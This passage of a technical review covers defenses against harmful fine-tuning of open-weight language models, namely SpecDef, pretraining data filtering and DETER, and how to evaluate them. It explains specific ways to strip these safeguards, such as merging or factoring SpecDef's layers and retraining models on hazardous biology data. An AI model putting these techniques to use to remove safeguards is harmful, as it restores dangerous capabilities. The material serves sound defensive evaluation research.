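The curvature is 10,000 in the $x$ direction and 1 in the $y$ direction, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-10{,}000\,\eta$ and $y$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.0002, $x$ overshoots zero and lands farther from it with every step, so training diverges. This limit on $\eta$ makes progress in $y$ slow. At $\eta=0.0001$, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

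For a whole model, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, $H$. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1(H)$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. If $L$ is the highest curvature that training can encounter, then $L\ge\sigma_1(H)$. Plain gradient descent brings the gradient down to size $\epsilon$ within about

$$\frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ is a point where the gradient is zero. For convex losses, the best method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{L}$, so even then a 10,000-fold increase in curvature means about 100 times as many steps. These are worst-case figures, and a particular run may need fewer.

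Under the formula, a defender could also increase the distance to $\theta_*$. Rosati and colleagues rejected this because a pretrained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks. They also considered trapping the optimizer in a bad local minimum. Such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and the randomness of training can free the optimizer from them, so curvature was the remaining option.

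The defender only needs to push the highest stable learning rate below the level at which updates become too small to have any numerical effect. Many language models stop learning below that level.

### How a weight matrix controls curvature

Consider a chain of three weights with output $f=w_3w_2w_1x$. Its mixed second derivative with respect to the outer two weights is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_1\,\partial w_3}=w_2\,x$$

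so multiplying $w_2$ by 1,000 multiplies this entry of the Hessian by 1,000. In a real network, the part of the Hessian that belongs to two layers can be a matrix product $ABC$, where $B$ is the weight matrix of another layer and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian is at least as large as that of any part, which gives a lower bound:

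$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ q\,\sigma_1(B)$$

The factor $q$ is the product of one singular value of $A$, one of $C$, and two cosines that measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. If either cosine is zero, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Otherwise, the defender can raise the curvature as far as necessary by raising $\sigma_1(B)$.

Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. In a three-layer network with $\sigma_1(B)=1{,}000$, the bound averaged 309 and the true value averaged 580. The bound applies to the curvature of the network's output. It also applies to the loss while the model fits the training data badly, which is expected early in a harmful run, but another term can dominate near the end.

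### What SpecDef does to the model

Greatly enlarging a weight matrix would normally ruin the model. SpecDef avoids this by adding a second layer that cancels the change. It splits a weight matrix into its singular values and directions, $\theta=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and multiplies the largest few singular values by a number $\alpha$. If $T$ is the diagonal matrix with $\alpha$ in those positions and 1 elsewhere, the two new layers are

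$$\theta'=U\,T\Sigma\,V^{\top},\qquad \theta^{\text{comp}}=U\,T^{-1}\,U^{\top},\qquad \theta^{\text{comp}}\,\theta'=\theta$$

Suppose the weights are single numbers and $\alpha=10{,}000$. A weight of 2 then becomes a weight of 20,000 followed by a compensating weight of 0.0001. An input of 1 still gives an output of 2, but changing the compensating weight by 0.001 changes that output by 20, whereas the same change to the original weight would have changed it by only 0.001.

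The developer does this once before release, without any training. It took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Rosati and colleagues modified the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices in their main language-model tests. Even at a multiplier of one billion, none of the five benchmark scores changed by more than one point.

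Those scores don't measure SpecDef's other drawbacks for users. It interferes with all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues also tried quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, as a possible attack, and found that it immediately made the model numerically unstable. Many honest users quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware, and they would have the same problem. Applying SpecDef to every layer can also double the size of the model.

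### The multiplier has to be high enough

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, they took a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and retrained it on WMDP-Bio questions. In another, they trained a safety-tuned model on harmful answers from BeaverTails. They ran each attack three times at each of five learning rates and counted a run as diverged if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. A diverged model fails the joint success condition even if its answers look harmful. This rule matters because the classifier for harmful answers sometimes flags gibberish.

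| Multiplier | WMDP-Bio: learning rates at which all three runs diverged | BeaverTails: learning rates at which all three runs diverged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2,500 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

So a multiplier that stops one attack may be far too low for another. With LoRA on GPT-OSS-20B, a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge at all three learning rates, but 1,000 did not.

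A low multiplier can even help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps remain stable. This happened most clearly when Rosati and colleagues combined SpecDef with RepNoise. With RepNoise alone, the model gave 9.8% harmful answers after 2,597 steps of harmful training at the lowest learning rate. With SpecDef added at a multiplier of 1,000, harmful answers reached about 70% in 40 steps, and no run diverged. SpecDef worked better with TAR, where it made training diverge at lower multipliers.

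The learning rates in these tests cover the range in which the undefended model trains. An attacker who knows about SpecDef would also try lower ones, since tiny changes to the compensating layers now have large effects. The BeaverTails results give some reason to expect this to work, because at a multiplier of 10,000, only the highest rate made every run diverge. Rosati and colleagues also note that defending against lower rates requires a larger multiplier or more defended layers. However, they searched much lower rates for a small network that classifies points on two spirals. SpecDef reduced the best learning rate for Adam, a close relative of AdamW, from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$, and accuracy at the best rate still fell from 81% to 65%. The same search on a language model, at high numerical precision, would show whether the protection at moderate multipliers persists at lower learning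 rates.

### Optimizers that respond to curvature

AdamW's rescaling of gradients responds to curvature only indirectly. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight separately and take shorter steps where it is high. Muon works on a whole matrix at a time and makes all the singular values of an update equal. Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon are all natural candidates for a defense-aware attack on SpecDef.

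None of these optimizers defeated SpecDef at high multipliers. On WMDP-Bio, every Sophia run diverged at a multiplier of 1,000, and every AdaHessian run diverged at 10,000. Muon was the most robust. At 1,000, none of its runs diverged, and at its highest learning rate it reached 62% accuracy in an average of 140 steps, compared with 316 without SpecDef. At 100,000, all of its runs diverged.

Muon seems to have been a stronger attack than AdamW, though Rosati and colleagues describe it as roughly comparable to Adam. At a multiplier of 1,000, every AdamW run had diverged at four of the five learning rates. The developer can respond by choosing a larger multiplier, which has almost no downside.

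The three-weight chain shows why estimating curvature one weight at a time doesn't help. The large second derivative is the mixed one, taken with respect to $w_1$ and $w_3$, while the second derivative of the output with respect to either weight alone is zero. In the spiral experiment, Rosati and colleagues computed the full Hessian and found the largest curvature in these mixed entries, which Sophia and AdaHessian don't estimate.

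Newton's method uses the whole Hessian, including the mixed entries, but the Hessian changes as the weights move. If it changes quickly, a step based on its current value soon becomes unreliable. Inflated weights can make it change faster, though Rosati and colleagues concede that their theory allows for this without guaranteeing it. Their experiment doesn't settle the question either, because Newton's method did poorly on the spirals even without SpecDef. It reached 62.5% accuracy without the defense and 62.1% with it.

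### Factoring the layers

The attack that does work uses SpecDef's own trick in reverse. An attacker can replace one layer whose largest singular value is $M$ by two successive layers with largest singular values $r$ and $M/r$. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, at $r=\sqrt{M}$. With $k$ layers in place of one, each needs only $M^{1/k}$:

$$\theta=U\Sigma V^{\top}=\left(U\Sigma^{1/k}U^{\top}\right)^{k-1}\left(U\Sigma^{1/k}V^{\top}\right)$$

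for a square matrix. The product is the original matrix, so the model's outputs do not change. Rosati and colleagues prove that for a network with $n$ layers, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers.

Suppose $M=10{,}000$ and the network has five layers. With $k=2$, the attacker adds at most five layers and the largest singular value falls to 100. With $k=4$, the attacker adds at most 15 and it falls to 10. To get down to some tolerable value $r$, the attacker needs

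$$k=\frac{\log M}{\log r}$$

If $r=10$, the defender has to square $M$, from 10,000 to 100 million, to double $k$ from 4 to 8.

The theorem limits the singular values of each matrix separately, but curvature depends on products of matrices, and two successive matrices that each scale their input by 100 can together scale it by 10,000. Determining whether training becomes stable again therefore also requires experiments.

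Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a single defended layer. The entries give the accuracy on WMDP-Bio and the number of steps to reach it:

| Layers added | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 62%, 130 steps | Diverged | Diverged |
| 2 | 61%, 80 steps | 60%, 100 steps | Diverged |
| 3 | 61%, 30 steps | 61%, 30 steps | 61%, 30 steps |

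The results fit the formula well. In every successful attack, the $k$-th root of the multiplier was at most 316, and in every failed one it was at least 1,000. Without SpecDef, the attack took 80 steps.

Defending every layer increases the memory and compute the attack needs, because even moderate singular values compound from layer to layer. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small model, which SpecDef enlarged from 360 to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defense then required about four times as many parameters at a multiplier of 100,000, six times at one million and ten times at ten million. At the highest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. At that speed, 100 steps take about 12 minutes. A tenfold increase would matter more for a large model. An 8-billion-parameter model that SpecDef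 had doubled in size would grow to about 160 billion parameters, too many to train on a single GPU.

### Merging is cheaper still

Against SpecDef as published, an attacker doesn't need any of these extra layers. The inflated matrix and its compensating layer are adjacent, with no nonlinear function between them, so multiplying them together gives back the original matrix, with its original size and singular values. The attacker can then fine-tune the model as if SpecDef had never been applied. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this attack and say that it makes SpecDef insecure. They did not try to hide the compensation, because the factoring attack would defeat a hidden version as well.

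Merging breaks this particular defense with almost no overhead, but the attacker has to know which layers belong together. Factoring makes the model larger, but it works even if the defender has disguised the compensation.

### Which defenses the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues combine the cost theorem with a second result, that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. This assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers) and their first two derivatives don't amplify their inputs much. Standard networks roughly meet these conditions, and the argument extends to attention and normalization layers under further technical assumptions. The result might not hold for a very unusual architecture, and it doesn't rule out other components raising curvature by a limited amount.

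They conclude in the main text that the attack applies to any open-weight defense that maximizes the time needed for harmful training, but their appendix supports a narrower claim. They examined the weight matrices of models protected by earlier defenses, including TAR and RepNoise, and found singular values much like those of the undefended model, with none above about 15. These defenses don't inflate curvature through large weights, so an attacker has no inflated matrix to factor. They therefore state in the appendix that their framework doesn't rule out these defenses as a class. The theorem also doesn't cover defenses that keep hazardous knowledge out of a model.

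The earlier defenses fail for other reasons. In the retraining tests that showed TAR and RepNoise to be vulnerable at higher learning rates, models protected by each of the ten earlier defenses, including one that filters the pretraining data, exceeded 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio at some ordinary learning rate. Rosati and colleagues also attacked several of these defenses with the curvature-aware optimizers. The table gives the fewest steps each optimizer needed to raise average accuracy above 60% without any run diverging. RMU and GradDiff are methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge.

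| Model | AdamW | Sophia | AdaHessian | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | 16 | 56 | 190 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 30 | 45 | 410 |
| TAR | 66 | 86 | Every run diverged | Not reached |
| RMU | 23 | 46 | 70 | Not reached |
| GradDiff | 50 | 73 | 313 | Not reached |

AdamW at its best learning rate matched or beat Sophia and AdaHessian on every model in the table. Rosati and colleagues report that those two optimizers were often more effective than Adam against these defenses, which is true at some learning rates. The batch sizes may have differed, so small differences in step counts mean little. An evaluator who has to choose should probably tune AdamW thoroughly before adding a curvature-aware optimizer.

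The researchers suspect that the earlier defenses work by making the harmful loss unusually flat in the directions that matter, so that steps of normal size achieve little. To test this, they increased the curvature by applying SpecDef to each defended model with a multiplier of only 10. The RepNoise model, which had reached 46% accuracy after 510 steps, now reached 63% after 26. The undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, but the RepNoise model had been at least five times slower than the undefended one and was now only slightly slower. This fits the flatness explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the learning rate had been too low, since raising the rate alone had worked about as well.

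### Accidental misuse and skilled attackers

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef for safety, where nobody is trying to remove the safeguards, but not for security, where somebody is. The case for using it for safety is reasonable. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without the user noticing, but a model that collapses into nonsense is hard to overlook.

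But SpecDef prevents the accidental loss of safety by also blocking the legitimate fine-tuning that the user wants to do. The user's easiest remedy is to merge the layers or download a copy that someone else has merged, which makes the accidental loss possible again. SpecDef is more useful for a model that people are only supposed to run, although they could not quantize it.

Rosati and colleagues write that convergence-rate control may deter attackers with little skill or computing power but not well-resourced ones. The computing budget hardly matters for the published version, because merging takes knowledge and very little computation, although it does matter for a disguised version that an attacker must factor. A defense-aware test should therefore give the attacker knowledge of the method before a larger computing budget.

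A defense that slowed only harmful training would be far more practical. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to build one using the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest, which is 10,000 in the two-weight example. For a linear model with squared error, the Hessian depends on both the data and the features the model computes, so the same features can make one task slow to learn and leave another easy. Zheng and colleagues develop their theory for linear models and report that the resulting training method also works on deep networks.

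Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*) combine high curvature with plateaus, regions where the loss is nearly flat. They report that this robustly protects language models against harmful fine-tuning, including attacks on open weights with varied training dynamics, while leaving the models largely trainable for other purposes. If that holds up, it removes SpecDef's main drawback.

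An evaluator can counter high curvature by factoring the weight matrices, if the curvature comes from large singular values, and can counter plateaus by raising the learning rate or mildly increasing the curvature. The evaluator should also try these attacks together, since a step long enough to cross a plateau may be too long for the steep directions, and factoring could make such a step stable.

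## Testing defenses that keep knowledge out of the model

The attacks described so far restore abilities that the released model still had. In the May 2026 version of *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower and colleagues generalize from this pattern and conjecture that if a defense only blocks access to a capability but leaves it in the weights, an attacker who controls the training can restore access. They regard truly removing a capability as an open problem.

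The conjecture is hard to test because it sets no limit on the attacker's budget, and because anyone can call a defense a lock once somebody has broken it. Neither version of the paper attacks a defense from the removal template. An evaluator therefore needs signs that distinguish a lock from a real absence of knowledge and don't depend on whether the attack eventually succeeds.

One sign that a model's knowledge is locked rather than absent is that it recovers after training on harmless data, as Qi and colleagues saw in TAR. Another is that training on some facts improves its answers about unrelated ones. An evaluator can check for this by training the model on half of a set of unrelated facts and testing it on the other half. A locked model should improve on the untrained half, because training restores access in general, while a model that never learned the facts should improve there only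 through what it can infer and what it picks up about the format of the test.

If a model never learned the facts, an attacker has to teach them to it through fine-tuning. An attacker who has enough data and keeps training will presumably succeed eventually, so the useful result is how much data and how many training steps this takes.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such a model in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the full dataset for one model and versions without documents about hazardous biology for the others.

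Their filter works in two stages. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier selects which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

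A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where chance is 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone to make the first version. In the second, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. The filtered models scored at chance on the second version, and they did no worse than the unfiltered model on general benchmarks.

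The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They ran the attack twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. For comparison, they defended the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains the model to make its hidden states on harmful text unrelated to the original ones. The filtered models withstood the fine-tuning better, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they outperformed defenses added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten.

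Training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. Both kinds of model had the same architecture and received the same training, so the difference is good evidence that circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, while filtering had kept most of it out.

Although the attack was long, it used only one collection of documents and one learning rate. The researchers describe only one other recipe, mixing in harmless text, and it didn't help the attack. They acknowledge that other attacks would probably extract more.

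### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training the model on it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a layperson without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as an ordinary model.

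Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of them resisted when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts. This result fits the conjecture well, since fine-tuning only had to undo the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. Looking up single facts therefore adds little danger. A model might help an attacker more by combining many documents into a workable plan, but their questions don't test whether it can do this.

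### About 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in their retraining tests, where it looks much less durable. At their highest learning rate, it passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps. That is two to six times as many steps as for models with defenses added after pretraining, which took roughly 20 to 66. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B took 10.

At the next learning rate down, the filtered model reached only 48% after 510 steps. The researchers caution that this is about the lowest rate at which its unfiltered base model learns effectively. The other defended models were versions of Llama, which learned at a learning rate ten times lower, so some of the filtered model's slowness may come from its base model. The proper undefended control is the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, attacked in the same way. Higher learning rates are also worth trying, because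 the filtered model improved so much between the two highest rates tested that its best rate may lie above both.

It is also doubtful that the filtered model learned much biology in 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard test, so the filtered model, at 62%, outscored a model that had read all the material. The undefended Llama rose from 48% to 61% in ten steps, too few to teach much virology. Both models probably improved partly by learning how to answer this kind of question, which can raise scores a lot on a test where picking the longest answer scores 46%.

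### Tokens to parity

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measure resistance by the amount of text an attacker needs, and they tune the attack separately for each model. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and train models with 113 million to about one billion parameters.

Their defense adds a second layer to filtering. They remove the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training text, and pretrain on the remainder. After every 50 ordinary steps they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical part of what they removed. In its simplest form this step is gradient ascent:

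$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}$ is the prediction error on medical text and $c$ sets the strength. The extra steps add about 2% to the cost of training.

The attacker fine-tunes the finished model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. Parity is the point at which the model predicts unseen PubMed text as well as a model that had read the unfiltered data. If $N(m)$ is the smallest number of tokens that brings model $m$ to parity under any attack tried, its resistance is

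$$R(m)=\frac{N(m)}{N(\text{filtered})}$$

The denominator of $R$ is the number of tokens needed to bring the filtered model to parity, so $R$ measures what a defense adds to filtering. The unfiltered model can't serve as the baseline because it is at parity before the attack begins and needs no tokens, which would make the denominator zero.

Glarou and Jaggi chose the attacker's settings more carefully than most developers of defenses do. They had pretrained the main models with Muon and let the attacker use it too, because AdamW was slower against these models. For each model they searched a range of learning rates, kept the fastest, and checked that the rates on either side were slower or never reached parity. They also varied the warm-up. The fastest attack with Muon used no warm-up, the reverse of what worked against TAR. A standard "adaptive" recipe with a long warm-up would therefore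 have made their defense look better than it is.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The middle columns show how many millions of PubMed tokens it takes to reach parity. Token filtering hides single medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. RMU, the unlearning method, modifies the filtered model after pretraining.

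The timing of gradient ascent mattered. When Glarou and Jaggi spread it through pretraining, the 521-million-parameter model needed 13.5 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, but only 1.06 times as many when they applied it to the same documents after pretraining.

A high loss before the attack is weak evidence of resistance. In one experiment, the ordinary and the suppressing steps shared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. The smallest model's initial medical loss was then 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 higher when the averages were separate. Yet both versions took about 1.6 times as many tokens to attack as a filtered model, because nearly all the additional loss vanished in the attack's first few steps. An evaluator who tested the models only before the attack would have strongly preferred the version with shared averages, which also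 did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

### How large the twentyfold advantage is

These budgets are tiny in absolute terms. Each attack step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model reached parity in two or three steps and the DETER model in about 51. Because the filtered model needed so few steps, a difference of one step changes the ratio substantially. $R$ would be about 17 if that model needed three steps and about 26 if it needed two. Glarou and Jaggi state that every method reached parity within the attack budget, and that 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the text the largest model saw in pretraining.

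Filtering lasted two or three steps here and up to 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and much of the difference is probably due to how each test defines success. Before the attack, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning can close such a small gap by teaching the model the vocabulary and style of medical articles, without teaching it many of the facts.

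Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this explanation. They measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical questions. For the filtered model with 521 million parameters, the loss on these answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 above it at parity. The attacker had caught up on medical prose without making progress on medical questions. For the DETER model, the gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, which is still considerable.

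Tokens to parity therefore probably understates how long it takes to teach usable knowledge. It also leaves out half of the joint success condition, which is that the model keeps its other abilities. On the way to parity, the DETER model's loss on general, non-medical questions rose from 0.28 above the unfiltered model's to 0.71 above it, so the attack damaged those abilities. A stricter measure would require the attacker to match the unfiltered model on medical questions and keep the loss on general ones within a set limit.

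Under longer attacks, DETER still beat ordinary filtering on medical questions but no longer beat token filtering. At the largest size, these attacks used about 16 million tokens, which is still a small amount.

### Whether suppression removes knowledge or adds a lock

A filtered model has missed nearly all the medical documents. If a suppressed model needs twenty times as much text as the filtered model to learn medicine, there are two possible reasons. Suppression may have removed medical knowledge that the filtered model picked up from other documents, or it may have left the weights in a state from which medicine is hard to learn. The second would be a lock, which an attacker could undo if Zloczower and colleagues' conjecture is right.

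Glarou and Jaggi's attack doesn't distinguish these, because they searched over training settings without trying to reverse the suppression. An obvious next test is to continue ordinary pretraining on non-medical text, without the suppressing steps, and then switch to PubMed. If $R$ falls toward 1, most of the added resistance was a lock. The evaluator should count the non-medical tokens toward the budget but report them separately, since they are much easier to obtain.

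### Where the attacker gets the lessons

O'Brien and colleagues make only modest claims about their 10,000-step result, because an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. Their whole attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting suitable material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

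When a defense locks knowledge inside a model, a handful of harmful examples can undo the model's refusals, but an attacker has to teach a filtered model each missing fact. The effort of gathering data for this protects the model only until somebody shares a suitable dataset. The documents a filter removes would make an excellent one, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution. They also note that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to its effect on the model.

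A defense-aware test of filtering should vary the fine-tuning data more than the optimizer. The evaluator could fine-tune the model on a small expert collection, a large unsorted one, and ordinary scientific papers that passed the filter, and report the cost of assembling each. More capable models may need less material, because they can infer more from the science that the filter allows. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weaker than other open models of their size, so testing them can't show how quickly a strong model would learn the filtered knowledge.

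### Harms that are not facts

Filtering suits hazards that depend on specialized knowledge found in a small share of documents. A fluent model can write threats, scams or hateful messages without such knowledge, so no filter can fully remove that ability.

Maini and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes less robust to hostile prompts than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of the same models and found that those trained on filtered data did not consistently resist fine-tuning better. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in their models and filters.

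Even for knowledge, the tests are distant proxies for a model's ability to help with an attack. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of facts related to biological threats, but an attack could also require laboratory skill, planning and interpreting images. A model could fail the test and still help with those parts, or pass it and be of little practical use.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping to make the models more resistant. Instead, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. False biology can't have taught them the right answers, so the researchers suspect that it made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests. An attack may raise a filtered model's score in the same way. Training on false documents as a control would show how much of the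 rise doesn't come from learning the facts.

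## How strong an attack must be

A claim that a defense withstands harmful fine-tuning covers every attack within some budget, so one successful attack within that budget refutes it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence for the claim than a successful one is against it, because the next attacker may choose another learning rate, dataset or loss.

Failures are weak evidence even about the attack that failed. If an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding in each run, the probability that it fails $n$ times in a row is

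$$(1-p)^n$$

An attack that succeeds 45% of the time still fails five times in a row about 5% of the time. After five failed runs, an evaluator can therefore rule out only success rates above 45% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 10% takes 29 straight failures, and both limits apply only to the attack that was tested.

In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues observed that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best ones hold for only several hundred steps. Some of this gap would appear even if everyone worked carefully, because a developer can stop testing once the attacks fail, while an outsider keeps going until one works.

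### What researchers ask of a test

Qi and colleagues ask developers to state which changes to a model a defense should withstand, and to test it within those limits with attacks designed for it. Even a defense that only stops honest users from accidentally weakening a model's refusals is useful if its developers promise nothing more. They compare defenses to certified safes for this reason.

Under this standard, a developer can choose limits so narrow that the claim is true but useless. TAR's revised claim of resistance to hundreds of training steps comes close to this, since an attacker can train past that limit with almost no extra resources. Developers should therefore accompany a stated budget with an estimate of the resources an attacker would need to exceed it.

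In the May 2026 version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues call the joint objective the minimum for an adaptive test and advise treating results from attacks on harmful loss alone as best-case estimates. In the later version, they drop the joint objective and rely on longer training and an undefended control, because harmful data alone was enough. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by starting with a long attack on harmful loss and adding the capability loss if that attack ruins the model.

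The work on SpecDef by Rosati and colleagues suggests that the attacker should also try optimizers that respond to curvature. But a well-tuned AdamW did at least as well as these optimizers against the earlier defenses, so trying them can only supplement a thorough search over learning rates.

These standards mostly fit together. Qi and colleagues ask the developer to say which attacks count, and the others name choices (the loss, the duration, the optimizer) that evaluators have neglected. The standards conflict when a defense holds for 500 steps and fails at 1,000, because it meets a 500-step claim but fails a longer test. Both results are correct, so an evaluator who reports only one will mislead some readers.

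### Checks and the mistakes they catch

**The evaluator should run each attack with several seeds and report the most harmful result.** A single run can make a defense look strong by luck, as the repeated attacks on TAR and RepNoise showed, and an attacker would keep the most harmful model and discard the others.

Averaging over attacks can also hide the worst result, as it did when the two LoRA attacks that succeeded against TAR were averaged with 26 others. Suppose 26 attacks leave a hazardous-knowledge score at 30% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 32%, which looks safe. Adding ten more variants of a failing attack would lower the average slightly without making the model safer. Qi and colleagues recommend emphasizing the worst case and, if a developer does report an average, accounting for groups of similar attacks.

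The highest score tends to rise with the number of runs, whatever the defense. The evaluator should therefore give the defended model and the undefended control the same number of runs and compare the highest score from each.

**The doubling test.** An evaluator may stop an attack too early and mistake a delay for protection. For attacks on image models, Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 that evaluators check for this by doubling the number of steps. If the attack does better, the shorter one had not finished.

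If adding training steps once changes little, the attack may still be too weak. TAR's attacker stayed on a high plateau for 500 steps, so going from 250 steps to 500 would have changed little, but going from 500 to 1,000 exposed the failures. Enough suitable data will eventually overcome defenses that keep knowledge out of a model, so for these the evaluator should report how harmfulness grows with training instead of looking for a point where it stops growing.

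Without an undefended model as a control, an evaluator can mistake a weak attack or a bug in the training code for a strong defense. The control needs its own hyperparameter search, because the learning rate that works best against the defended model may work poorly on the undefended one.

Measuring a model's capability alongside its harmfulness catches broken models, which can look either safe or harmful. When Hossain and colleagues let their search maximize harmfulness without limiting damage to the model, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

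A single capability test can miss a lot of damage to a model, including damage from the defense itself. Before any attack, TAR had lowered accuracy on MMLU by only about ten points, but Qi and colleagues found that it had also lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.7% to 21.1%, and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 56.1% to 24.9%.

Evaluators should put equal effort into searching for attacks on each defense. If they try 40 attack settings against one defense and two against another, the second will probably look stronger. They should also search for the best settings for each defense, since its developers may have chosen settings for a different model. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weak LoRA attack with little harmful data. Tuning helped against this attack. On Qwen3-8B, for example, Booster lowered the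 harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The researchers then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model, and at full strength these attacks raised the score to at least 0.82 in every case.

A fair test tunes the defense first and the attack second, because the attacker moves last. Booster would have looked excellent if the test had stopped after tuning the defense.

Even a large search for attacks can miss the one change that defeats a defense if nobody thought to include it. Designing an attack around the defense's own mechanism catches this omission.

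Zloczower and colleagues report about 2,500 GPU-hours for the experiments in their May version, and about twice that including failed and preliminary runs. Scoring took far longer than attacking, so an evaluator could save most of the time by scoring every candidate attack on a small sample of prompts, then only the most successful on the full set. The final comparison would need fresh prompts, because the best score on a small sample is partly luck.

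### TamperBench

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, describes the broadest published search of this kind. Its main comparison covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with methods including TAR and circuit breaking. For these, the researchers used weights published by the defenses' developers.

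Each model faces nine attacks:

- Two use harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to imitate accidental damage.
- Three use harmful data: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning in several languages.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with the kinds of prompts people use to get around refusals.
- One leaves the weights alone and disturbs the model's internal representations while it answers.

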